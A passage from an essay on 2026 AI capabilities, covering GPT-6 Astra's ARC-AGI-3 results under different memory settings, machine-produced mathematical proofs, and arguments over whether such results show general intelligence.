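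Astra's most striking result in the assessment was on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in one arrangement and 99.9% in another.

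The two scores differ mainly because of how much the model could remember. A game takes many moves, so the testing software sends Astra a long series of requests. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard arrangement let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other arrangement used OpenAI's features, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two published scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this makes little difference. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

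Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves affected its score far more than increasing its reasoning effort. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning effort. In the standard arrangement, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard arrangement, which also treats every company's model alike. But people remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher scores are probably the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use. However, ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning behind those scores.

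At the maximum setting with OpenAI's features, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had drawn its comparison group of about 500 people from the general public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. It called the result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

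### Depth and breadth in the mathematical results

The proofs of 2026 are the best evidence of how deeply machines can reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether closed loops can cover every link of certain networks exactly twice. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society noted that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The society warned against crediting one system with the work of several.

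These results show much less about breadth. Epoch AI's argument predicts the greatest success in mathematics, so the proofs would look much the same whether or not AGI was near. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people were mistaking benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. They included solutions to open mathematical problems in the misread evidence. Astra's scores are uneven in the expected direction. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The AGI Society lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but only the first test has little room left for improvement.

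A model can also seem narrow because of how it was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved a famous conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the testing software, which had discarded the model's reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The original score partly reflected the software, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed that mathematical ability doesn't carry over to other tasks.

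Reasoning models have therefore come closer to AGI on ARC Prize's measure, which is how efficiently a system learns new skills. It is less clear that they have come closer on OpenAI's economic definition, because proofs and games are a small part of the work people do. Results in mathematics also show a limit of Eliot's scale. He put superhuman ability at Level 6, above competence in every area of law, so a system that surpassed every lawyer in contract disputes but could do nothing else would stay at Level 4. In mathematics, superhuman results came before anyone had shown that a system could match people in every area.
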